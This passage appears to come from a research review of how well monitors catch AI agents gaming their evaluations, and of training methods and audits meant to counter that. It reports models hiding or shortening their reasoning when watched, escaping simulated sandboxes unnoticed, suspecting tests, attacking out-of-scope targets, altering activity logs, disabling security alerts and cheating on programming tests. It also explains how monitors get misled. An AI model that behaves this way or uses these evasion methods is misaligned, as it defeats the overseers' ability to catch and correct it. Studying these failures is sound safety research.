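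In the most encouraging result, researchers gave Astra extra mathematics problems to solve unnoticed while doing another task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read everything it wrote and looked for irrelevant mathematics caught it doing so every time. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for the model reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

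*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that inference, and the objection seems right. A harmful task may require written reasoning, but that reasoning need not be incriminating. If the purchasing agent wanted C to win, it could write out every delivery date and running total and leave out only its preference. The notes would help it carry out the plan and still look innocent. The monitor in OpenAI's test also had the advantage of a known target, mathematics.

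AISI has tested whether models can evade monitors that see only their actions. The models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unreleased model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it does not name, reached 32%.

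The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which were 64% of the total. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 16% is closer to what the tested model did when asked, and the 45% is closer to what it could do if willing. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither figure describes the released model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

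### When a model learns that a monitor is reading

In the March study, mentioning the monitor without asking the model to evade it raised controllability slightly. Astra reacted more strongly. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, in one evaluation, just telling the model about the monitoring made it shorten its chain of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* adds that some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

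Korbak said that the shortening can be disproportionate. *Astra is hard to monitor* takes this to mean that Astra cuts its reasoning mainly when it is doing something a monitor would object to, and concludes that the model knows it is misbehaving and chooses to hide it. Selective shortening is more worrying than general terseness under observation, which would be easy to explain without any motive. But models now train on many descriptions of companies reading chains of thought, and Haskins, Chughtai and Engels have shown that documents about a monitor can change a model's reasoning even if no reward depends on it. Astra's behaviour is therefore good evidence that it responds to monitoring, but weaker evidence that it has an aim that monitoring would frustrate.

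Monitors caught less of Astra's cheating when researchers asked it to be harder to monitor than when they asked it to be easier to monitor. But asking it to be easier to monitor didn't seem to help compared with not asking at all. This is odd if Astra has a general skill at managing its monitors, since one might expect showing more of its work to be the simpler request.

OpenAI found no successful evasion on tasks that Astra could not do without written reasoning. Korbak stressed that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice, which check actions as well as reasoning, still worked reliably.

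### Models that suspect a test

Models may also work out that they are being tested. Suspecting a test is usually called evaluation awareness, and it is closely related to what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding agent Codex, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

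Other developers' models do this too. In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Both findings come from 凤凰网's account of the AISI report.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about their graders respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle might conclude that the tester wants it to find a way round. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on them also tended to do better in real use. But a developer can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by assuming that they always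 behave worse in real use than in tests.

All these percentages count only suspicions that a model wrote down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's next release, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and argues that in some cases the older model had already been aware without writing it down. As models gain control over their reasoning, a fall in these rates would be hard to interpret, because the models might suspect less or might just write less about it.

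### What models do unprompted

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability without telling it to evade anything, and reported a substantial decrease from earlier models. This is partly because Astra writes less, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that even a monitor with access to everything did significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Astra remained almost perfectly monitorable on some tests, and *Astra is hard to monitor* finds the decline concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. Its author suspects that these are the areas where a model has most reason to be guarded. Astra may also need less written reasoning in these areas, which would produce the same pattern.

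Although Astra is harder to monitor, OpenAI says it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol.

The fall in flags doesn't by itself show an equal fall in misbehaviour, because the monitor may miss more cases from one model than from another. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 cases from Sol but only 40 from Astra, Astra would have half as many flags without behaving any better. Missed cases probably don't explain the whole improvement, since OpenAI reports that monitors reading only actions work better on Astra than on earlier models.

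Some unprompted misbehaviour has been easy to see in a model's reasoning. AISI tested whether Astra would attack third parties outside its assigned scope in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra completed a full simulated attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went past them anyway. Telling it that anything not listed was out of scope substantially reduced the behaviour.

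In real work, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, as when a requirement loosened during delegation. Yet their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence of successful tampering with reasoning, according to 凤凰网. In another incident, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Someone who saw only the disabled alerts might well have suspected an attempt to escape oversight.

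This is the most direct evidence against the idea that current agents routinely disguise their reasoning, but it is unavoidably limited because investigators are least likely to find the disguises that succeed. In a September update to the system card, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI's report contains no data on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use, so nobody can yet use the results on ability to estimate how often it happens.

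### Whether reading the reasoning helps a monitor

Until recently, most evidence suggested that a monitor does better when it can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Reasoning has also helped in investigating an incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation. According to Infobae, he said the investigation would have been greatly hampered without the chains of thought.

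In a simulation reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in transcripts of GPT-6 Astra's work. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the transcripts with a violation when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

OpenAI did not report how many transcripts AISI compared, or why the monitor did worse. If both percentages describe the same set of transcripts and are rounded to the nearest whole percent, the set must contain at least 37, the smallest number that fits both (7 out of 37 is 18.9%, and 19 out of 37 is 51.4%). With 37 independent transcripts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way, so a 32-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The evidence would be much weaker if the transcripts were repeated runs of a few scenarios.

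Miss rates alone don't show which monitor is better overall, because a monitor can avoid missing anything by flagging everything. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 results, uses a measure that accounts for this:

score = share of violations flagged × share of harmless cases left alone

In AISI's test, the monitor flagged 81% of violations without the reasoning and 49% with it. Suppose it correctly passed 50% of harmless transcripts without the reasoning and 90% with it. Multiplying the two rates would give scores of 0.81 × 0.50 ≈ 0.41 without the reasoning and 0.49 × 0.90 ≈ 0.44 with it, so the monitor would score slightly higher with the reasoning. If the false-alarm rates were equal, it would score much lower with the reasoning. Under either assumption, missing half the violations would alarm a developer worried about one catastrophic action.

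The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for actions that looked suspicious on their own. That would fit the earlier cases in which a monitor reasoned its way out of a correct suspicion and a jury of models accepted a coherent but wrong analysis. It would also explain why reading the reasoning can help in some tests and hurt in others. Exame cites work from the machine-learning conference ICML in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Reasoning makes the monitor's job easier when it admits to cheating, as in "the tests are too hard, so I'll fake the result", but when it argues that a forbidden step is permitted, the monitor has to be able to reject the argument.

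AISI also raises the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots. GPT-6.2 Astra may have found GPT-6 Astra's justifications convincing because it would have reasoned the same way. Giving the same transcripts to a monitor from another developer would test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

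## What makes a process check harder to game

The monitor that missed more violations after reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had plenty of text, but the text seems to have misled it. Developers can train agents to write more informative reasoning, or give evaluators evidence that the agents didn't write. Most of these measures help mainly against one or two forms of gaming.

### Rewarding explanations that predict other answers

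If the purchasing agent writes in its notes that the manager's preference broke a tie, a reader can predict that the agent might not choose C without the email. Researchers already use such predictions to measure faithfulness. Hase and Potts (2026) turned them into a training reward in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

In one experiment, researchers added a cue, such as the user's opinion, to questions with two possible answers. The model answered each question with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer, then predicted the model's answer without the cue. Training reinforced reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict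 correctly. Claiming that every cue had an influence would not work, because the simulator would then predict a different answer even when the cue had changed nothing.

When GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer to a logic problem because of a cue, a monitor caught it 12% of the time before this training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had said he was saving, and added that she thought it wasn't. The model originally agreed and called the act minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally say the act was wrong but would adjust its response to her view. It still told her what she wanted to hear, because the training rewards disclosing an influence but neither rewards nor penalizes following it. An evaluator who forbids the influence can now reject the answer on the basis of that disclosure.

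The method works much less well on cues that argue against an option. Hase and Potts score monitors by the square root of the measure used in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. Training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A purchasing agent trained on emails that praise suppliers might therefore still not mention an email that criticises supplier A.

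Gains were also small when another model wrote more varied changes to the questions, for example by swapping "most" for "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions it rose because the answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. An agent can exploit this by always recommending C, which makes its answers perfectly predictable whatever its notes contain. Hase and Potts partly guard against this by giving more weight to cases where the reasoning improves on a forecast made from the answer alone. They found no transfer between the two kinds of changed question, so a developer would probably have to vary many kinds of influence and would still miss any that nobody thought of.

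### Training for monitorability

Anwar and colleagues wanted a reward that doesn't depend on guessing the influence in advance. Their method rewards reasoning for carrying information about the output that follows, and it uses no monitor during training. Earlier researchers had rewarded a monitor's accuracy directly, with limited and inconsistent gains, and doing so can also teach a model what that monitor misses.

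The model attempts the same prompt several times. For each attempt, the reward compares the probability of the output after its own reasoning with the average probability of that output after the reasoning from every attempt:

reward = [ln *p*(output after its own reasoning) − ln(average *p* after each attempt's reasoning)] ÷ length of output

Suppose the purchasing agent makes four attempts and recommends C in one of them. The probability of recommending C is 0.9 given the notes from that attempt, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 given the notes from the other three. The average is 0.4, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.81. If C were equally likely given all four sets of notes, the reward would be 0. Anwar and colleagues cap the highest quarter of rewards so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

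The same model writes the reasoning and supplies the probabilities, so it could raise its reward by inventing a private code. To discourage this, the training limits how far the model can change what it does after a given piece of reasoning. The limit applies to the χ² divergence, the sum of (new probability − old probability)² ÷ old probability over the possible outputs. If the model used to choose A or C equally often after some piece of reasoning and now chooses C 90% of the time after the same reasoning, the divergence is 0.4²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 0.64. The programming experiment set the limit at 0.4.

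Anwar and colleagues tried to repair the model that cheated on programming tests and the one that denied product defects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates shows that uncaught cheating fell from about 85% of programs to 17%, and uncaught denials fell from about 34% of replies to 2%. False alarms on the programs stayed low, at 3.9%. Without the χ² limit, the monitor caught more of the remaining cheating, but it wrongly flagged 20.1% of programs without cheating, and fewer programs worked.

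Much of the improvement in programming came from better behaviour. The original cheating model wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time when given the repaired model's notes, compared with 12.0% after its own notes. The repaired model had mostly learned to write notes that lead to honest work, though its remaining cheating was also easier to catch.

The third experiment used the method to repair reasoning that had lost content through training for brevity. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability score while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost score. These figures need replication. Another comparison in the same paper reports an average of 3.465 for the repaired models on the science questions, slightly below the 3.480 for the compressed model they started from. The two evaluations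 probably used different settings.

A model could game this reward too. It could write "I will recommend C" in its notes, which would make them highly informative about the recommendation, whatever reasons they give. The reward also compares attempts at a single prompt, so if the manager's email leads the model to recommend C every time, the notes earn 0 for that recommendation whether or not they mention the email's influence. The χ² limit keeps the meaning of the notes close to what it was before this training, so it would preserve any code the model already used in them.

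Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks open while selectively concealing things. They tested whether the training had increased the model's control over its reasoning and found no meaningful increase after adjusting for length. This is mildly reassuring, but they had deliberately damaged the models before repairing them, and nobody has shown that the method repairs concealment that arose on its own in a stronger agent.

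### Training solutions that a weaker evaluator can check

Informative reasoning can still be wrong. Prover-verifier games address this by training a model against a checker that learns to catch its mistakes. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up a contest between a powerful prover, which tries to get a "yes" whether or not that is right, and a weaker verifier, which tries to be correct. They wanted a verifier that some prover can always convince when the answer is yes (completeness) and that no prover can convince when the answer is no (soundness).

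In one of their tasks, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the most plausible-looking location it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send nothing informative, because the verifier could use any informative message against it. The game reliably leads to a sound rule when the verifier commits first, before it knows the particular case, and the prover then responds. A rule that holds up against the prover's best response doesn't need to be secret, which is useful when an agent can work out how its evaluator judges.

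Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded one model for convincing a small verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle. People also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, the solutions became much harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. Training with the game improved accuracy and kept solutions about as easy to judge as at the start.

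Training this way gave lower accuracy than training on answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original accuracies at 60% and 80%, and tried to close the gap by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form that a small verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that the single model may also have done worse because it could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

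These games are meant to discourage steps that persuade an evaluator without being correct. They don't establish that the steps produced the answer, since the translator writes its argument after the solver has finished. This is harmless in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or when. In the purchasing task, however, a translator could write a tidy, checkable comparison for a choice that the email had already settled. Training also requires problems with known answers, which are scarce for business decisions.

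### Rare audits with large penalties

An evaluator may be able to check only some work thoroughly. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes that a small chance of detection can deter gaming if the penalty is large enough to make up for it. He borrows the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

If cheating gains *g* when nobody notices and an audit catches it with probability *p*, a penalty *F* makes cheating unprofitable when:

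(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F* < 0, so *F* > *g* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If an agent gains 1 from cheating undetected and has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 99 to deter it. For Christiano's plagiarised story, the evaluator could compare each story with one book drawn at random from the library. If the library holds ten million books and the story copies only one, the penalty would have to exceed 9,999,999 for the same gain.

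The chance of detection, *p*, is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the problem. If one purchase in fifty is audited, *p* is 1% only if a full investigation, such as rerunning the agent without the email and checking every delivery record, uncovers half of the cheating. If the audit can't detect a certain trick, *p* is zero for that trick and no penalty is large enough to deter it. The evaluator also has to know roughly how large *p* is. Saunders suggests using a low estimate, which raises the penalty and still deters actions that the agent knows are forbidden.

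With penalties this large, even rare false alarms can remove nearly all the expected reward for honest work. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 and an audit wrongly condemns it 0.5% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.995 × 0.5 − 0.005 × 99, or about 0.003. Saunders points out a similar problem when an agent is unsure whether it has broken a rule. A writer afraid of accidental plagiarism would rather discuss an obscure blog post than Shakespeare, because so many books about Shakespeare might contain something similar. The agent would also prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden.

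Saunders assumes that the agent understands the reward scheme and acts on its expected value. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may not do this, because it learns from the rewards it has received. If it cheats 100 times at a 1% risk of detection, there is a 37% chance that no audit catches it, in which case training reinforces the cheating every time. The penalty also has to matter to the agent. An agent that cares about its score has reason to avoid losing 99 points, but one that wants supplier C to win for some other reason may accept the loss, or wait for a decision that it expects nobody to audit.

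### Evidence from the network's activations

An audit could include the agent's internal state as well as its records. The simplest tool is a probe, which developers train on labeled examples, such as safe and unsafe replies. Anwar and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three safety benchmarks and used a probe to predict, from partly finished reasoning, whether the reply would be safe. On one benchmark, training for monitorability raised the probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, from 71.4% to 80.2%. The better of the two text monitors improved from 63.8% to 74.6%, so the probe was more accurate both before and after training.

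A probe learns to detect only what its training labels record. For example, a probe trained to predict whether the purchasing agent has read the manager's email doesn't show whether the email affected the agent's choice.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic published a method that can be used without first listing what one suspects. Their "Jacobian lens" identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages the effects of internal activations on later output over many contexts. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares these concepts with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and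 use for deliberate reasoning. The concepts appear in a band of the network's intermediate layers, according to the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*).

An evaluator can use such a tool without taking a position on consciousness. If the tool shows that the agent is ready to say "manager" while comparing delivery times, but the agent's notes never mention him, the evaluator has a good reason to rerun the task without the email. The reading doesn't prove that the manager influenced the comparison, since a model that has just read an email about him may hold the concept without using it. Bownds also reports that most of the model's processing happens outside this accessible part. The tool might miss a preference for C that operated there, and a reading based on an average over many contexts may be wrong in an unusual one.

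According to Taylor's account of a 2026 AISI report, developers are starting to use simple activation probes in some products, but more advanced activation methods are still too immature for broad use where safety depends on them. One open question is whether reinforcement learning changes a model's internal concepts enough to make effective probes harder to train afterwards.

### Comparing reasons with actions and results

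Many claims in an agent's notes are easier to check. If the purchasing agent writes that C delivered 48 of its last 50 orders on time, the evaluator can look at the delivery records. If the agent writes that it will contact all three suppliers, the evaluator can check the log to see whether it did. These checks catch false claims and broken promises, but they don't catch notes that compare the suppliers accurately and leave out the email.

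Checking results can reveal small biases that no single case would show. Suppose the company reviews ten past purchases and finds that the agent rated C's quality too high in at least nine. If each error were equally likely to favor C or count against it, the chance of this would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The same review could expose a plan that spread its bias over many approved steps. But the review comes after the purchases, and a developer using MONA would have to keep the results out of the reward for the earlier steps.

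Actions alone give an evaluator less evidence. Taylor describes monitoring them as a minimum level of oversight for tasks where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Disabling a security alert is one such action, but recommending a slightly worse supplier isn't, because an honest agent might do the same.

### Evaluators with different blind spots

Combining evaluators works best if they fail in different cases. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *m* of violations, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. The share that both miss is:

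*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two monitors each miss 20% of cases, 4% get past both when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same cases. In that last situation, the second monitor catches nothing the first misses and may add false alarms.

Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence that similarity between an agent and its evaluator is also a weakness. Their game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust from round to round, possibly because the prover could more easily simulate its mistakes. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

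*Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that present oversight methods are likely to erode unless developers intervene. Taylor's summary recommends combining reasoning monitors, action monitors, tests and probes. It also recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources out of training, so that developers can use them to independently check the sources they do train on.

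This advice complicates the case for rewarding predictive or monitorable reasoning. A developer who trains on reasoning, instead of hiding it from graders, can no longer treat it as independent evidence and needs another source to find out whether the training worked. Probes are a natural candidate if they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons, and how much monitoring methods overlap is one of the questions Taylor most wants researchers to study. A developer could plant violations to measure the overlap between two particular evaluators, much as an audit with test explanations can expose a bad verifier before training.

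### Disclosing what has changed

All these checks depend on facts that can change from one model to the next, such as whether the model still needs written reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five of them:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and verify relevant details of the architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning;
- how it scores on a range of faithfulness tests;
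- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system;
- how much the reasoning improves on monitoring actions alone.

They chose these five from 21 candidates for how informative and practical each would be. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no company reports all five, but each of the five has been reported by at least one company. Outside access comes first on the list because nobody can reproduce the other measurements without the reasoning. Companies have a reason to resist giving access, since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning.

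Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers have less opportunity to train for a good score. But companies are hard to compare when they use different tests, a problem that Davies and Bearman already see in current reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and using the measurements in decisions about development and deployment. Evaluators working inside each company could reduce both problems by running the same unpublished tests on every model. Davies and Bearman want such evaluators, or an independent verification body, to repeat their audit with deeper access.

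Publicity alone has had limited effect. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, and the disclosure drew wide attention, including from Axios in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), but the company released the model anyway. Disclosure is still useful to anyone who relies on an old safety argument. Taylor recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that the claims don't "silently expire".

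### Matching measures to forms of gaming

The table leaves out disclosure, which can show evaluators that another check has weakened but doesn't directly catch any agent. The first column covers both reasons written after the decision and reasons that omit the deciding factor. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and few of the measures have been tested against a capable agent trying to defeat them.

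| Measure | Reasons that don't account for the choice | Steps that only look right to the evaluator | Hidden encoding | Harm split across approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding predictive explanations | Good for influences that developers vary in training | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Training for monitorability | Partial; can miss an influence that acts on every attempt | Restored some openness after monitor pressure | Makes new codes costly, but not existing ones | Untested |
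| Prover-verifier games | No help | Good where training has known answers | No help | Only if the verifier can recognise the combined flaw |
| Random deep audits | Good if the audit varies the right influence | Good if false alarms are rare | Only if the audit can expose the code | Good if the audit covers the whole plan |
| Checks on activations | Useful leads that need a causal test | Can flag behaviour that the labels cover | May reveal what the text hides | Early evidence only |
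| Comparing reasons with records and results | Weak in one case, better over many | Good for false claims | Only through its effects | Good, but often late |
| Evaluators with different blind spots | Helps if one can vary the inputs | Helps if their errors differ | Helps if one can read more than text | Helps if one sees the whole plan |
| Rewording the notes | No help | No help | Good for codes in wording, poor for codes in meaning | No help |
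| MONA | No help | Can reward steps that merely impress the approver | Removes some of the reward for it | Good against plans learned from later reward |
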